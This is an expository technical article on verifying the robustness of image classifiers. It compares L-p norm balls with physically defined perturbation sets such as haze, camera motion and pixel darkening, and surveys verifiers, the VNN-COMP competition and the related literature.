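# Physically realistic perturbation sets for verifying the robustness of image classifiers

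## Robustness verification and the L-p ball

Robustness verification means trying to prove that a neural network keeps its answer when its input changes within stated limits. Researchers work on this because an image classifier can label nearly every test photograph correctly and still change its answer after an alteration that a person would hardly notice. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) shows slightly altered pictures of cars that a well-trained network labelled as a bird, a frog, an airplane and a horse.

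A robustness proof shows that a network gives the same label to every image in a perturbation set, which is a set of altered versions of one original image. Most researchers use an L-p ball, which contains every image within a fixed mathematical distance of the original. Others build the set from physical changes, such as darkened pixels, a sticker on a road sign, a longer exposure, blur or a camera that has moved.

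### Images, classifiers and local robustness

A greyscale image with $n$ pixels is a list of $n$ intensities, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and so a point in $[0,1]^n$. Colour triples the count: a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 intensities. A classifier is a function $f$ that turns this list into one score per class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. Write $S(x)$ for the perturbation set around an original image $x$. The classifier is locally robust on $S(x)$ if

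$$\operatorname{argmax} f(x') = \operatorname{argmax} f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \in S(x).$$

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, give this definition with an L-p ball in place of $S(x)$, but it makes sense for a set of any shape. The property is local because it concerns the surroundings of a single image. It doesn't require the label to be correct, so a network that classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign can still be robust at that image.

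Verifiers usually work with margins. If $c$ is the top class on the original image, the margin against another class $j$ is $f_c(x') - f_j(x')$. Local robustness holds when every margin stays above zero throughout $S(x)$, so a proof needs only a positive lower bound on each margin, even if the bound is loose.

### Three balls on a two-pixel image

An L-p ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around an image $x$ contains all images $x'$ with $\|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon$. The L-infinity distance is the largest absolute change to any one pixel, the L2 distance is the Euclidean distance, and the L1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes. For the two-pixel image $x = (0.6, 0.3)$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the L-infinity ball is the square $[0.5, 0.7] \times [0.2, 0.4]$, the L2 ball is the disc that just fits inside the square, and the L1 ball is a diamond inside the disc.

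| Altered image | L-infinity distance | L2 distance | L1 distance | Balls that contain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.64, 0.34) | 0.04 | 0.057 | 0.08 | all three |
| (0.67, 0.37) | 0.07 | 0.099 | 0.14 | L-infinity and L2 |
| (0.70, 0.40) | 0.10 | 0.141 | 0.20 | L-infinity only |

The shapes differ little with two pixels but greatly with many, so a radius is meaningful only when the norm is known. For example, brightening every pixel of a 28 by 28 image of a handwritten digit by 0.1 produces an image on the edge of the L-infinity ball of radius 0.1, but its L2 distance from the original is 2.8 and its L1 distance is 78.4.

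### Testing, attacking and proving

Testing can run the network on only some members of the perturbation set. If each of the 784 pixels in a digit image can stay the same or move one step up or down on the usual 256-level grey scale, the set already contains $3^{784}$ images, a number with 375 digits.

An attack searches for a failure. The common method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly computes which small change to the pixels lowers the margin fastest, takes a step that way, and moves the result back into the set if it has left. Anyone can confirm a successful attack by running the network on the image it found, but an unsuccessful attack doesn't prove that the set contains no failures. Every problem in SoundnessBench, a collection of test problems for verifiers, contains a planted failure that PGD has trouble finding, so a verifier that claims to prove robustness on any of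 them is almost certainly faulty.

A verifier aims at a statement about the whole set. It can return a proof that the classifier is robust, a counterexample (a member of the set on which the answer changes), or "unknown", which in practice includes running out of time. Two properties describe how far to trust it:

- A verifier is sound if the property really holds whenever it reports a proof.
- A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always ends with a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete one may stop at "unknown" however long it runs.

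A robustness guarantee requires soundness but not completeness, and many useful verifiers are sound but incomplete. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) collects descriptions of verification tools by their makers. PyRAT's makers claim soundness in general and completeness for one family of networks. SobolBox samples the set and refines the most extreme outputs, and its maker labels its positive answers "high-confidence but unsound". Some methods instead offer a probabilistic guarantee about most of the set.

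### ReLU units and the difficulty of exact proof

PyRAT's completeness claim covers networks built from ReLU units. Each unit takes a weighted sum $z$ of the previous layer's values and outputs $\max(0, z)$, so positive sums pass through unchanged and negative ones become zero. Everything else in a plain ReLU network is linear, so all the difficulty in verifying it comes from the change in slope at $z = 0$.

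Suppose a verifier has shown that $z$ stays between $l$ and $u$ over the perturbation set. If $l \ge 0$, the unit always outputs $z$, and if $u \le 0$, it always outputs zero. In both cases the unit is stable, and the verifier can treat it as linear. If $l < 0 < u$, the unit is unstable, because some images in the set fall on each side of the kink. Each unstable unit doubles the number of linear cases that an exact proof may have to consider, so 30 of them allow up to about a billion. A larger perturbation set tends to make more units unstable, which is one reason proofs get harder as the radius grows.

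*Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, describes formal verification as NP-complete, meaning that every known exact method takes exponential time in the worst case. Kaulen and colleagues describe a competition benchmark that shows why. Edoardo Manino took random logical formulas of a classic hard type (3-SAT) and turned each into a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Each network has a counterexample exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies its formula, so a verifier that was always fast on these networks would also solve the formulas quickly. Another benchmark, Relusplitter, isolates the role of the unstable units by rewriting a network to have more of them while computing the same function. This makes the proof harder even though the property to prove is unchanged.

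### Two ways to obtain a proof

A toy network on the two-pixel image shows both methods at work. Let $d = x_1 - x_2$, and let the margin be

$$m = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(d - 0.3) - \mathrm{ReLU}(d) + 0.35.$$

On the square above, $d$ ranges from 0.1 to 0.5. The unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(d)$ is stable, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(d-0.3)$ is unstable.

Bound propagation computes limits on every unit, layer by layer, until it has limits on the margin. The crudest version keeps one interval per unit. In the example, the unstable unit lies between 0 and 0.2 and the stable one between 0.1 and 0.5, so the margin is at least $0 - 0.5 + 0.35 = -0.15$, and the verifier returns "unknown". This bound is too low because it combines values that no single image produces, since the unstable unit is at 0.2 when the stable one reaches 0.5. Better versions keep track of such links by replacing each unstable unit with straight lines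 above and below it. This is a relaxation, meaning a simpler set that contains the exact behaviour. Any line $\alpha(d-0.3)$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 lies below the unstable unit. With $\alpha = 0$ or $\alpha = 1$ the bound on the margin is still $-0.15$, but with $\alpha = 0.5$ the terms in $d$ cancel and the bound becomes $0.05$, which proves robustness. α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, which takes little computation and runs well on graphics processors. In a large network, though, the error from relaxing many unstable units accumulates, and there may be no choice of slopes that proves robustness.

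Case splitting removes the slack by treating the two sides of an unstable unit's kink separately. In the toy example, the margin is $0.35 - d$ for $d \le 0.3$ and $d - 0.25$ for $d \ge 0.3$, so it is at least 0.05 in both cases. In a real network, each case still contains other unstable units, so the verifier computes bounds for the case, closes it if they are positive, and otherwise splits again. This procedure, called branch and bound, stops when every case is closed, when one yields a genuine counterexample, or when time runs out. Some verifiers pass small networks to a mixed-integer programming solver, which does a similar search over binary variables. NeuralSAT uses a technique from logic solvers to learn from each dead end and avoid exploring it twice. A verifier can also split the perturbation set itself, which works well when few quantities vary.

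Most strong tools combine the two, and often run an attack first, since finding a counterexample quickly avoids wasting time on an impossible proof. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier, runs PGD and then two kinds of bound propagation. If those fail, it returns "unknown" rather than splitting the problem into cases, so it is incomplete.

### Why the L-p ball became the standard

Convenience seems to explain much of the L-p ball's popularity. One number, the radius, fixes the size of the set. The L-infinity ball is also easy to encode because it is a box, with independent lower and upper limits for each pixel, which is exactly the input that interval bounds start from. Two groups that use the same network, images, norm and radius can also compare how many images each certified.

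Some work motivated by physical changes to images still defines its perturbations with a norm. In an early example, Huang and colleagues wanted guarantees against scratches and changes in camera angle and lighting. Their framework lets the user choose the permitted manipulations, but they defined the region around an image by a diameter under a chosen norm, "for simplicity". A newer benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers in the verification competition cites occlusion, shade and changes of perspective as road hazards, but specifies L-infinity balls with radii from 1 to 15 grey levels.

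Robustness results for the same L-p ball are less comparable than they appear. Le and Cao trained ten small networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, changing only the random seed, and ran a leading verifier on 100 test images for each network. Accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points across seeds, but the share of images certified at an L-infinity radius of 0.007 averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Small changes in the radius also had a large effect, with the average falling from 81.6% at 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008. The largest gains in eleven papers on certified robustness that they surveyed ran from about 2 to 10 points, and none of the eleven gave confidence intervals. Ten seeds of one architecture give only a rough estimate of the size of the effect. An image also counts as certified only if the proof finishes within five minutes,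 so part of the spread may come from how hard each network is to verify. Even so, a difference of a few points between two single networks is poor evidence that one training method is better than another.

### VNN-COMP and its input format

The main venue for comparing verifiers is the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which has run every year since 2020. Teams submit tools, anyone may propose benchmarks, and the organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, earns nothing for "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

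Each problem consists of a network in ONNX, a common file format for trained models, and a property in VNN-LIB, a small query language. In the style of VNN-LIB 1.0, the two-pixel problem with two classes reads:

```
(assert (and (<= 0.5 X0) (<= X0 0.7)))
(assert (and (<= 0.2 X1) (<= X1 0.4)))
(assert (<= Y0 Y1))
```

`X0` and `X1` are the pixels, and `Y0` and `Y1` are the scores. The file describes a counterexample, an image in the square for which class 0 does not score higher than class 1, so an answer of "unsatisfiable" certifies robustness. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, criticize this first version for having no formal grammar, which led tools to accept incompatible dialects, and for allowing only one network with one input and one output. Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced a successor with a formal grammar and support for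 several networks in one query.

α,β-CROWN, which joins optimised linear bounds to branch and bound, won every edition from 2021 to 2025. It won again in 2026, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. PyRAT came third and NeuralSAT fourth. Second place went to a newcomer, Vibecheck, which its two authors produced in two months with an AI coding assistant. Kaulen and colleagues had already observed a year earlier that the best tools were converging on linear bounds plus branch and bound, computed on graphics processors.

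The competition has also exposed a gap between proofs and running software, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while computers round them. In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that changed the network's answer on one machine but not on another. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues required the counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly. They allowed an error of up to 0.0001 in the outputs, but a counterexample that needed this allowance could not overturn another tool's proof.

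Most of the image problems in the competition still use L-infinity balls, but at least three benchmarks in the 2026 edition do not use them exclusively. MetaRoom uses indoor scenes seen by a camera that moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a tiny fraction of a degree. It gives verifiers the computed lowest and highest values of each pixel during the motion, which form a box with a different width for every pixel. The distribution-shift benchmark places a generative network in front of a digit classifier. The generator produces sheared versions of a digit, and the perturbation set comes from a ball in the generator's internal coordinates rather than in pixel space. The VGGNet16 benchmark uses a network with 138 million parameters and allows changes to randomly selected pixels, from a single one up to all 150,528 input values. When all the values can change, the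 set is an ordinary L-infinity ball. Together the three benchmarks supply 190 of the edition's 3,618 problems.

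## How physically defined sets differ from norm balls

To build a perturbation set from a physical change, one needs a formula for the change and a range for its settings. In symbols,

$$S(x) = \{\,T(x,\theta) : \theta \in \Theta\,\},$$

where $T$ computes an altered image from the original $x$ and a list of parameters $\theta$, and $\Theta$ contains the allowed values of those parameters. An L-p ball also fits this form, with $T(x,\theta) = x + \theta$ and one parameter per pixel. The difference therefore lies in the choice of $T$ and $\Theta$.

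Uniform haze is a simple case. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, a method for checking classifiers against haze, contrast changes and blur, model it by mixing every pixel with a fixed haze colour $C$:

$$T(x,\theta)_i = (1-\theta)\,x_i + \theta\,C.$$

At $\theta = 0$ the image is unchanged, and at $\theta = 1$ it is a solid colour. For the two-pixel image $(0.6, 0.3)$ used earlier, white haze ($C = 1$) with $\theta$ between 0 and 0.2 produces a line segment from $(0.6, 0.3)$ to $(0.68, 0.44)$.

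### The shape of a physical set

In this short segment, one shared parameter sets both pixels, so they change together. If haze has raised the first pixel to 0.64, the second must be at 0.37, whereas in an L-infinity ball the value of one pixel doesn't limit any other. Unlike a ball, the segment also allows change in only one direction, because white haze never darkens a pixel. Sets that model shade likewise never brighten one.

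A physically defined set also depends on the image. Haze moves every pixel the same fraction of the way to white, so a darker pixel might change by up to 0.14 and a brighter one by only 0.08, while a white pixel doesn't change at all. An L-p ball has the same shape around every image, except where pixel values are cut off at 0 and 1.

Other physical changes depart further from the ball. A sticker alters the pixels it covers and leaves the rest unchanged. If it can go in any of several places, the set is a union of separate pieces, one for each place. Rotations and camera movements produce curved sets. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026), one pixel of a traffic-sign picture goes from black to white to grey as the camera turns through 10 degrees. The average of two images in a curved set may lie outside the set. For example,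 averaging a photograph with a rotated copy of itself gives a double exposure rather than the image a camera would record at half the angle.

A physical set can exclude the original image, for example when the sticker is always present or the haze range starts at 0.1. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, in *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, rule this out by assuming that a parameter value of zero returns the original. Without that assumption, the verifier must prove that all members of the set share one label and also check that the original has that label.

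### Perturbation dimension

The perturbation dimension $r$ is the number of parameters that can vary independently within the set. Uniform haze has $r = 1$ whether the image has two pixels or is a photograph with 150,528 input values. The table compares four sets on a colour image with 3,072 input values.

| Perturbation set | Intensities that can change | $r$ | Largest possible change to one intensity |
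|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity ball of radius 0.01 | 3,072 | 3,072 | 0.01 |
| White haze up to $\theta = 0.5$ | 3,072 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The same haze, then a common brightness offset of up to 0.1 | 3,072 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 20 chosen intensities, each lowered by up to 0.3 | 20 | 20 | 0.3 |

The dimension of a perturbation set is thus distinct from the number of pixels affected and the size of the change. The haze set contains far larger changes than the ball, but they all lie along one line.

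Counting the symbols in a formula can overstate $r$. Two brightness offsets applied in sequence have the same effect as a single offset, so together they contribute one dimension. A parameter also counts only if it varies within $\Theta$. The general camera model of Durand and colleagues has twelve parameters, six for the camera's starting pose and six for its change of pose, but only the yaw angle varies in their worked example, so $r$ is 1.

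A low dimension makes thorough testing feasible. Testing every combination of ten values per parameter takes ten images when $r = 1$ and $10^{3072}$ when $r = 3072$. Paterson and colleagues searched for the lowest haze level at which each of two small networks mislabelled a speed-limit sign, once by testing individual haze levels and once with a formal verifier. They found that the two methods agreed on all 30 images, but noted that the methods could disagree on others, because a test at one haze level doesn't rule out a failure at a lower one.

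### The enclosing box

Most verifiers accept only boxes as input, so the obvious way to give them a physical set is to use its enclosing box, the smallest box that contains it. The enclosing box of the haze segment is $[0.60, 0.68] \times [0.30, 0.44]$.

The box contains many images that haze can't produce, such as $(0.68, 0.30)$. Suppose a classifier changes its answer when the first pixel exceeds the second by more than 0.35. Haze shrinks the difference from 0.30 to 0.24, so the answer never changes. But at the corner $(0.68, 0.30)$ the difference is 0.38, so a verifier working on the box will return that corner as a spurious counterexample. According to Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, verifiers designed for balls perform very poorly on sets like the haze set because they lose the dependencies between pixels.

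A single unit shows how much the dependencies can matter. Let its input be a weighted sum $z$ of four pixels with weights $+1, -1, +1, -1$. If each pixel can shift independently by up to 0.1, the worst case raises the pixels with positive weights and lowers the others, and $z$ moves by 0.4. If all four pixels shift by the same amount $b$, the change in $z$ is $b - b + b - b = 0$. For general weights $w_i$ and shifts of up to $\varepsilon$, the largest change in $z$ is

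$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| \ \text{ for independent shifts}, \qquad \varepsilon \,\Bigl|\sum_i w_i\Bigr| \ \text{ for a common shift}.$$

With four weights of $+1$, both expressions give 0.4. Coupling the pixels therefore helps only where their effects cancel. A unit that detects edges has weights of both signs, so it may barely respond to a common shift, but a unit that measures overall brightness responds as strongly to a common shift as it would to independent shifts.

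The smallest box containing the common shift is exactly the set of independent shifts, so a verifier that uses the box loses all the benefit of modeling the shift as common. If $z$ is 0.2 on the original image, the box gives a range from $-0.2$ to $0.6$ and makes the unit unstable, even though the common shift leaves $z$ at 0.2.

A verifier can preserve the dependencies between pixels if $T$ is placed in front of the network as an extra layer, so that the verifier's input is $\theta$ instead of the pixels. For haze this is exact, because every pixel is a linear function of $\theta$ once the original image is fixed. Paterson and colleagues extended Marabou, a complete verifier for networks of ReLU and similar units, to do this. If $T$ is nonlinear, the verifier first needs linear bounds on each pixel as a function of $\theta$, which introduce some approximation error. Even with the dependencies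 preserved, a proof can still fail because the error from relaxing units deeper in the network is too large.

### Which certificates cover which sets

A proof of robustness on one set also holds on every subset. White haze up to level $\theta$ changes no pixel by more than $\theta$, so a certificate on the L-infinity ball of radius $\theta$ also certifies robustness to that haze. A proof for haze doesn't certify the ball, because it doesn't cover most of the ball. Counterexamples carry over from a set to any larger set that contains it. If a hazy image changes the label, the classifier isn't robust on any ball that contains that image, but a counterexample from the ball isn't necessarily a hazy image.

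In practice, networks tend to fail on norm balls far too small to cover a useful range of physical changes. For the two small speed-sign networks, Paterson and colleagues list the smallest L-infinity change and the lowest haze level that altered the label on each of six images. The L-infinity changes range from 0.002 to 0.010, and the haze levels from 0.225 to 0.830. A certificate for a ball of radius just under 0.010 would cover only haze too thin for anyone to notice.

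The two measures can also rank networks differently. On one sign, network 1A failed at an L-infinity change of 0.002 and network 1B at 0.006, yet 1A withstood haze up to 0.623 and 1B only up to 0.525. On another, both failed at 0.002, but 1A withstood twice as much haze as 1B. These are selected examples, and the L-infinity values are close to the 0.002 resolution that DeepCert used in its haze tests, so the rankings on that measure are rough. The gap between 0.01 and 0.2 or more is much too wide to result from the resolution.

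A larger ball would cover denser haze, but no classifier can be robust on arbitrarily large balls. Pixel intensities lie between 0 and 1, so the uniform grey image with every pixel at 0.5 belongs to the L-infinity ball of radius 0.5 around every possible image. A classifier that labels one picture as a cat and another as a truck can't be robust on the balls of radius 0.5 around both, because it would have to give the grey image both labels. Better verifiers or training can't change this, because the argument doesn't depend on how the classifier works.

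The limit usually applies at a smaller radius. The midpoint between two images is half their distance from each, so a classifier that labels them differently can't be robust at that radius around both. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, gives two handwritten digits from different classes that are only 3.21 apart in L2 distance, so their midpoint is about 1.6 from each. The uniform brightening by 0.1 described earlier moves a digit image by 2.8. Any L2 ball large enough to contain that harmless change is therefore too large to certify around both digits.

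Physical sets have a similar limit. Full haze turns every picture into the same solid colour. The two most accurate networks in the DeepCert speed-sign experiment both labelled this blank image as one particular class, so signs of that class seemed almost immune to haze, while accuracy on the other classes fell as haze increased. The range $\Theta$ must end while the picture still shows its subject. Within that range, a physical set can include far larger changes than any norm ball allows, because it leaves out the directions that lead to other objects.

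### L-p robustness as a test of vision systems

Researchers often justify small L-p balls by assuming that images close in the norm look alike to people. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, argue that closeness is neither necessary nor sufficient for similarity. To show that it isn't necessary, they measured the distance between two 32 by 32 pixel images and slightly shifted or rotated copies. The copies look almost the same to a person, but the L-infinity distance was at least 0.87 out of a possible 1. They therefore lie outside even the ball of radius 0.5, within which no classifier can be robust.

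Three online studies tested sufficiency with 399 participants, who chose one of ten labels for each image. One group saw original images, a second saw images altered to fool a network but not people, and a third saw images altered to fool both. The two kinds of altered image were at similar or identical distances from the originals. The L0 distance in the table counts changed pixels. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small colour photographs.

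| Images and distance | People's accuracy on originals | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, L0, 4 to 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 distance of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity distance of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A network that kept its answer on the images in the last column would often disagree with people. However, this result depends on large distances and very small images. An L-infinity distance of 0.1 is about 25 grey levels, and Sharif and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to fool people at lower thresholds. The objection about sufficiency is therefore weak for a ball with a radius of one or two grey levels. The objection about necessity grows stronger as the radius shrinks, because a smaller ball excludes more harmless changes.

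Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, object to the assumption, shared by more than fifty papers on defences, that an attacker receives a random image and may change it only within a small L-p ball. They looked for a real system whose attackers would face such a restriction and found no compelling example. For instance, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over.

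One experiment tested a digit classifier that had resisted every known attack within an L-infinity radius of 0.3. A new attack changed the background freely but left the digit's strokes and a narrow margin around them alone. The digit stayed readable, but the classifier failed on every image. Drawing a randomly oriented line across the image also fooled the classifier, after a median of six attempts. Cameras rarely capture scribbled backgrounds like these, so the experiment doesn't estimate how often such a classifier would fail in use. It does show that a classifier can be robust within a norm ball yet fail completely on readable images far outside it. Those images are so far from the originals that a ball large enough to contain them would also contain other digits.

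L-p robustness partly carries over to other kinds of change. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained networks on L-infinity attacks and tested them on six other attacks, including simulated fog, simulated snow and elastic warping. A score of 100 meant that a network matched the best accuracy achievable by training on the attack being tested. Ordinary training scored 14.0 on average over the six attacks. Training with an L-infinity radius of 4 grey levels raised this to 42.3, but a radius of 32 brought it down to 31.8, even though the score against L-infinity attacks rose from 72.1 to 88.1. Moderate L-p training helped against changes the network had never seen, while heavy training seems to have fitted the network to the L-infinity ball, making it less robust to other changes. These scores come from attacks, so they don't guarantee robustness.

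More recently, Durand and colleagues tested networks from the verification competition against changes in camera position and angle, and reported systematic weaknesses in some of them. Some of these networks may also be fragile within L-p balls, so the result doesn't measure how much robustness transfers from L-p balls to camera changes. It does mean that a network's use as a standard verification benchmark isn't evidence that it can cope with a moving camera.

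Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) defend norm balls in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, though they concede that the balls match real threats poorly. A ball is precise enough to support claims that others can check, and defining it requires no model of weather or cameras. Carlini and colleagues also argue that a network that fails on small L-p balls will almost certainly fail under more realistic threats, so robustness within these balls is a minimum requirement.

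Whether that last step holds depends on how much freedom the realistic threat allows. An attacker who can alter pixels at will, and can also rotate the image or add a sticker, can produce every perturbation in the ball, so failure on the ball implies failure against that attacker. Haze allows far less freedom, and the speed-sign networks that failed at an L-infinity change of 0.002 withstood haze levels above 0.2. Failing the L-p test is weak evidence of failure on a narrow physical set. Balls are easier to defend as a shared yardstick, because they need no agreed model of fog and a small one rarely leaves doubt about whether the correct label has changed.

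### Choosing the formula and the range

A physical formula makes a set realistic only if the formula describes the change well and its parameters have a justified range. Uniform haze, for example, assumes that everything in the picture is equally far away, which is reasonable for a close crop of a road sign but not for a whole street. The camera model of Durand and colleagues assumes a flat subject, known lens distortion and nothing that blocks the view as the camera moves. A certificate covers the images that $T$ produces, so its guarantee for real images depends on these assumptions.

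The range $\Theta$ should come from measurements or from the system's operating specification. For road vehicles and aircraft, engineers call the conditions in which a system is meant to work its operational design domain. A specification might say that the system operates only when visibility is at least 200 metres, and this has to be turned into a limit on $\theta$. Paterson and colleagues describe their haze parameter only as a proxy for density. One common definition of visibility is the distance $V$ over which 5% of a light beam survives. In uniform haze, the fraction that survives over a distance $d$ is then $0.05^{d/V}$, which gives

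$$\theta = 1 - 0.05^{\,d/V}.$$

For a sign 50 metres away, visibility of 200 metres corresponds to $\theta \approx 0.53$ and visibility of 1,000 metres to $\theta \approx 0.14$. The lowest failing haze level in the six examples, 0.225, corresponds to visibility of about 590 metres. The conversion is approximate because it assumes that pixel intensities are proportional to light, and most image files store them on a different scale. Even so, it lets an engineer compare the threshold with weather records.

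If a parameter's range is too narrow, the certificate doesn't cover the conditions on the road, and if it is too wide, the proof can fail because of images that never occur. Separate intervals for haze and contrast add more of these images, because they admit pairs of values that never occur together. A certificate can also mislead if it leaves a parameter out. In the speed-sign experiment, one network was relatively robust to haze but performed poorly when contrast changed, so a certificate for haze alone would have been a bad guide to its behaviour in other conditions.

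A low-dimensional set, such as one with $r = 1$, will also almost never contain a real photograph, because sensor noise moves every pixel slightly off its modelled value. Adding a small independent change at each pixel on top of $T$ allows for this noise, in effect surrounding every modelled image with a small L-infinity ball. The certificate then tolerates small errors in the model, but the perturbation dimension rises to at least the number of pixels.

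## Darkening and brightening selected pixels

The simplest alternatives to the L-p ball still let each pixel change independently, but limit which pixels can change and in which direction. They require no model of haze or cameras. Verification researchers have used them mainly to represent changes in lighting, by letting bright pixels become brighter or go dark.

### Brightening pixels that are nearly white

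Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018), in *AI2*, presented a verifier that takes a simple shape containing all the altered images and pushes it through a network layer by layer. They tested it on a brightening set with a single setting, $\delta$. Any pixel with a value of at least $1-\delta$ can rise as far as 1, each by its own amount, and all other pixels stay fixed:

$$x'_i \in [x_i, 1] \ \text{ if } x_i \ge 1-\delta, \qquad x'_i = x_i \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

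For the three-pixel image $(0.6, 0.85, 0.9)$ and $\delta = 0.2$, the first pixel stays at 0.6, the second ranges over $[0.85, 1]$ and the third over $[0.9, 1]$, so the perturbation dimension $r$ is 2.

Raising $\delta$ makes more pixels eligible but does not change the range of pixels that were already eligible, whereas raising the radius of a ball lets every pixel move further. In the example, only the third pixel is eligible at $\delta = 0.1$ and all three are at $\delta = 0.4$, but the third pixel's range is $[0.9, 1]$ in both cases. The set therefore grows only by gaining dimensions, although each new pixel is darker than the earlier ones and so can brighten more. On one handwritten 8, $\delta = 0.085$ makes 84 of the 784 pixels eligible.

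No pixel changes by more than $\delta$, so the set lies inside the L-infinity ball of radius $\delta$, and a robustness certificate for that ball also holds for the set. The set is itself a box in which the fixed pixels have intervals of zero width, so a verifier that accepts only boxes can represent the input set exactly.

Dependencies still arise inside the network, because many units respond to the same pixels. Gehr and colleagues tested AI2 on ten MNIST images at six values of $\delta$, from 0.001 to 0.085, using a convolutional network. When AI2 kept one interval per unit, it proved none of the images robust at $\delta = 0.025$ or above. With zonotopes, which also record linear relationships between units, it proved eight of the ten robust at both 0.025 and 0.045. Intervals and zonotopes can both represent the input set exactly, so the difference comes from the precision each loses inside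 the network.

### Darkening bright pixels to near black

The "brightening attack" in *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (Tran, Bak and colleagues, 2020) actually darkens pixels. It replaces every pixel value $x_i$ of at least $d$, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, with any value between 0 and $\delta x_i$. The experiments used $\delta$ = 0.005, 0.01 and 0.015, so a selected pixel of 250 ends up between 0 and 3.75 with the largest $\delta$.

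Here $d$ sets the dimension of the perturbation set, and $\delta$ sets the width of each selected pixel's range. Over 100 digit images, thresholds of 250, 245 and 240 selected 15, 21 and 25 pixels on average. Since $\delta$ is far below 1, no selected pixel can keep its original value, so the original image is outside the set. Tran and colleagues therefore started from correctly classified images and required the classifier to give every image in the set the correct label.

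Because the settings are separate, their effects can be compared. On the smallest of three networks, their method certified 87 of the 100 images at $d = 250$ for all three values of $\delta$. At $d = 240$ it certified 73, 72 and 71. Tripling the width of the ranges reduced the number of certified images by at most two, while including about ten more pixels reduced it by at least 14.

Dimension probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because lowering the threshold also blackens more of the digit's stroke, and the network may actually misclassify some of the altered digits. The ranges are only one to four grey levels wide, so all the images in a set look nearly the same, and the share certified should be close to the network's accuracy on digits with those pixels blackened. The two larger networks seem to have classified such digits more accurately, since the same method certified at least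 88 images in every setting.

An ImageStar, the data structure behind these proofs, describes a set of images as

$$\{\,c + \textstyle\sum_i \alpha_i v_i : \alpha \text{ satisfies given linear constraints}\,\},$$

where $c$ is an anchor image and each $v_i$ is an image that the coefficient $\alpha_i$ scales. For independent darkening, each $v_i$ contains a single non-zero pixel and each $\alpha_i$ has its own interval. The format doesn't require this independence, because one $v_i$ can cover many pixels and a linear constraint can tie several coefficients together.

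### Darkening sets for segmentation networks

Later darkening studies concern semantic segmentation networks, which assign a class such as road, car or sky to every pixel of an image. Verification therefore has to consider a label for each output pixel instead of one for the whole image. A road scene of 720 by 960 pixels has 691,200 labels, and changing one input pixel can also affect the labels of its neighbours. Tran, Pal and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks Using Relaxed Reachability*, introduced robustness proofs for such networks and measured robustness partly by the percentage of output pixels whose label is proven not to change.

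In *Benchmark*, Pal, Lee and Johnson define a darkening set inspired by that work. It selects pixels above 150 on the 0 to 255 scale and lowers them by an amount $\epsilon$ between $1-\Delta$ and 1 grey level. Their general formula for attacks has a separate coefficient for each pixel, but the darkening formula has a single $\epsilon$, so read literally it has one shared parameter and $r = 1$. If a specification file instead lists separate bounds for each selected pixel, $r$ equals the number of those pixels, which can be dozens even in a small digit image.

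Such a set can also contain very few images that a camera could deliver, because ordinary image files store grey levels as whole numbers. If $\Delta$ is below 1, the only whole-number reduction in the range is 1, so the set contains exactly one storable image, in which every selected pixel is one level darker. Running the network once on that image would settle the question for stored images, whichever way one reads the formula. The benchmark is still useful for comparing verifiers, but its darkening is too slight to represent a change in lighting.

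Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, used much larger darkening sets. They write each altered image as

$$x' = x + \sum_{i=1}^{r} \lambda(i)\, x_i^{\text{noise}}, \qquad \underline{\lambda}(i) \le \lambda(i) \le \overline{\lambda}(i),$$

where each noise image $x_i^{\text{noise}}$ darkens one colour channel of one pixel and $\lambda(i)$ controls the amount. To choose the pixels, they find those whose intensity exceeds 150/255 in every channel and draw $r'$ of them at random. Each channel varies separately, so

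$$r = (\text{number of channels}) \times r'.$$

In the largest case, they selected 41,472 pixels of a colour road scene, or 6% of the image, which gives $r = 124{,}416$. They also darkened up to 15,726 pixels in greyscale chest X-rays and 5,544 in scans from OCTA-500, a set of retinal images. With one channel, $r$ is the number of pixels. Their guarantees are probabilistic.

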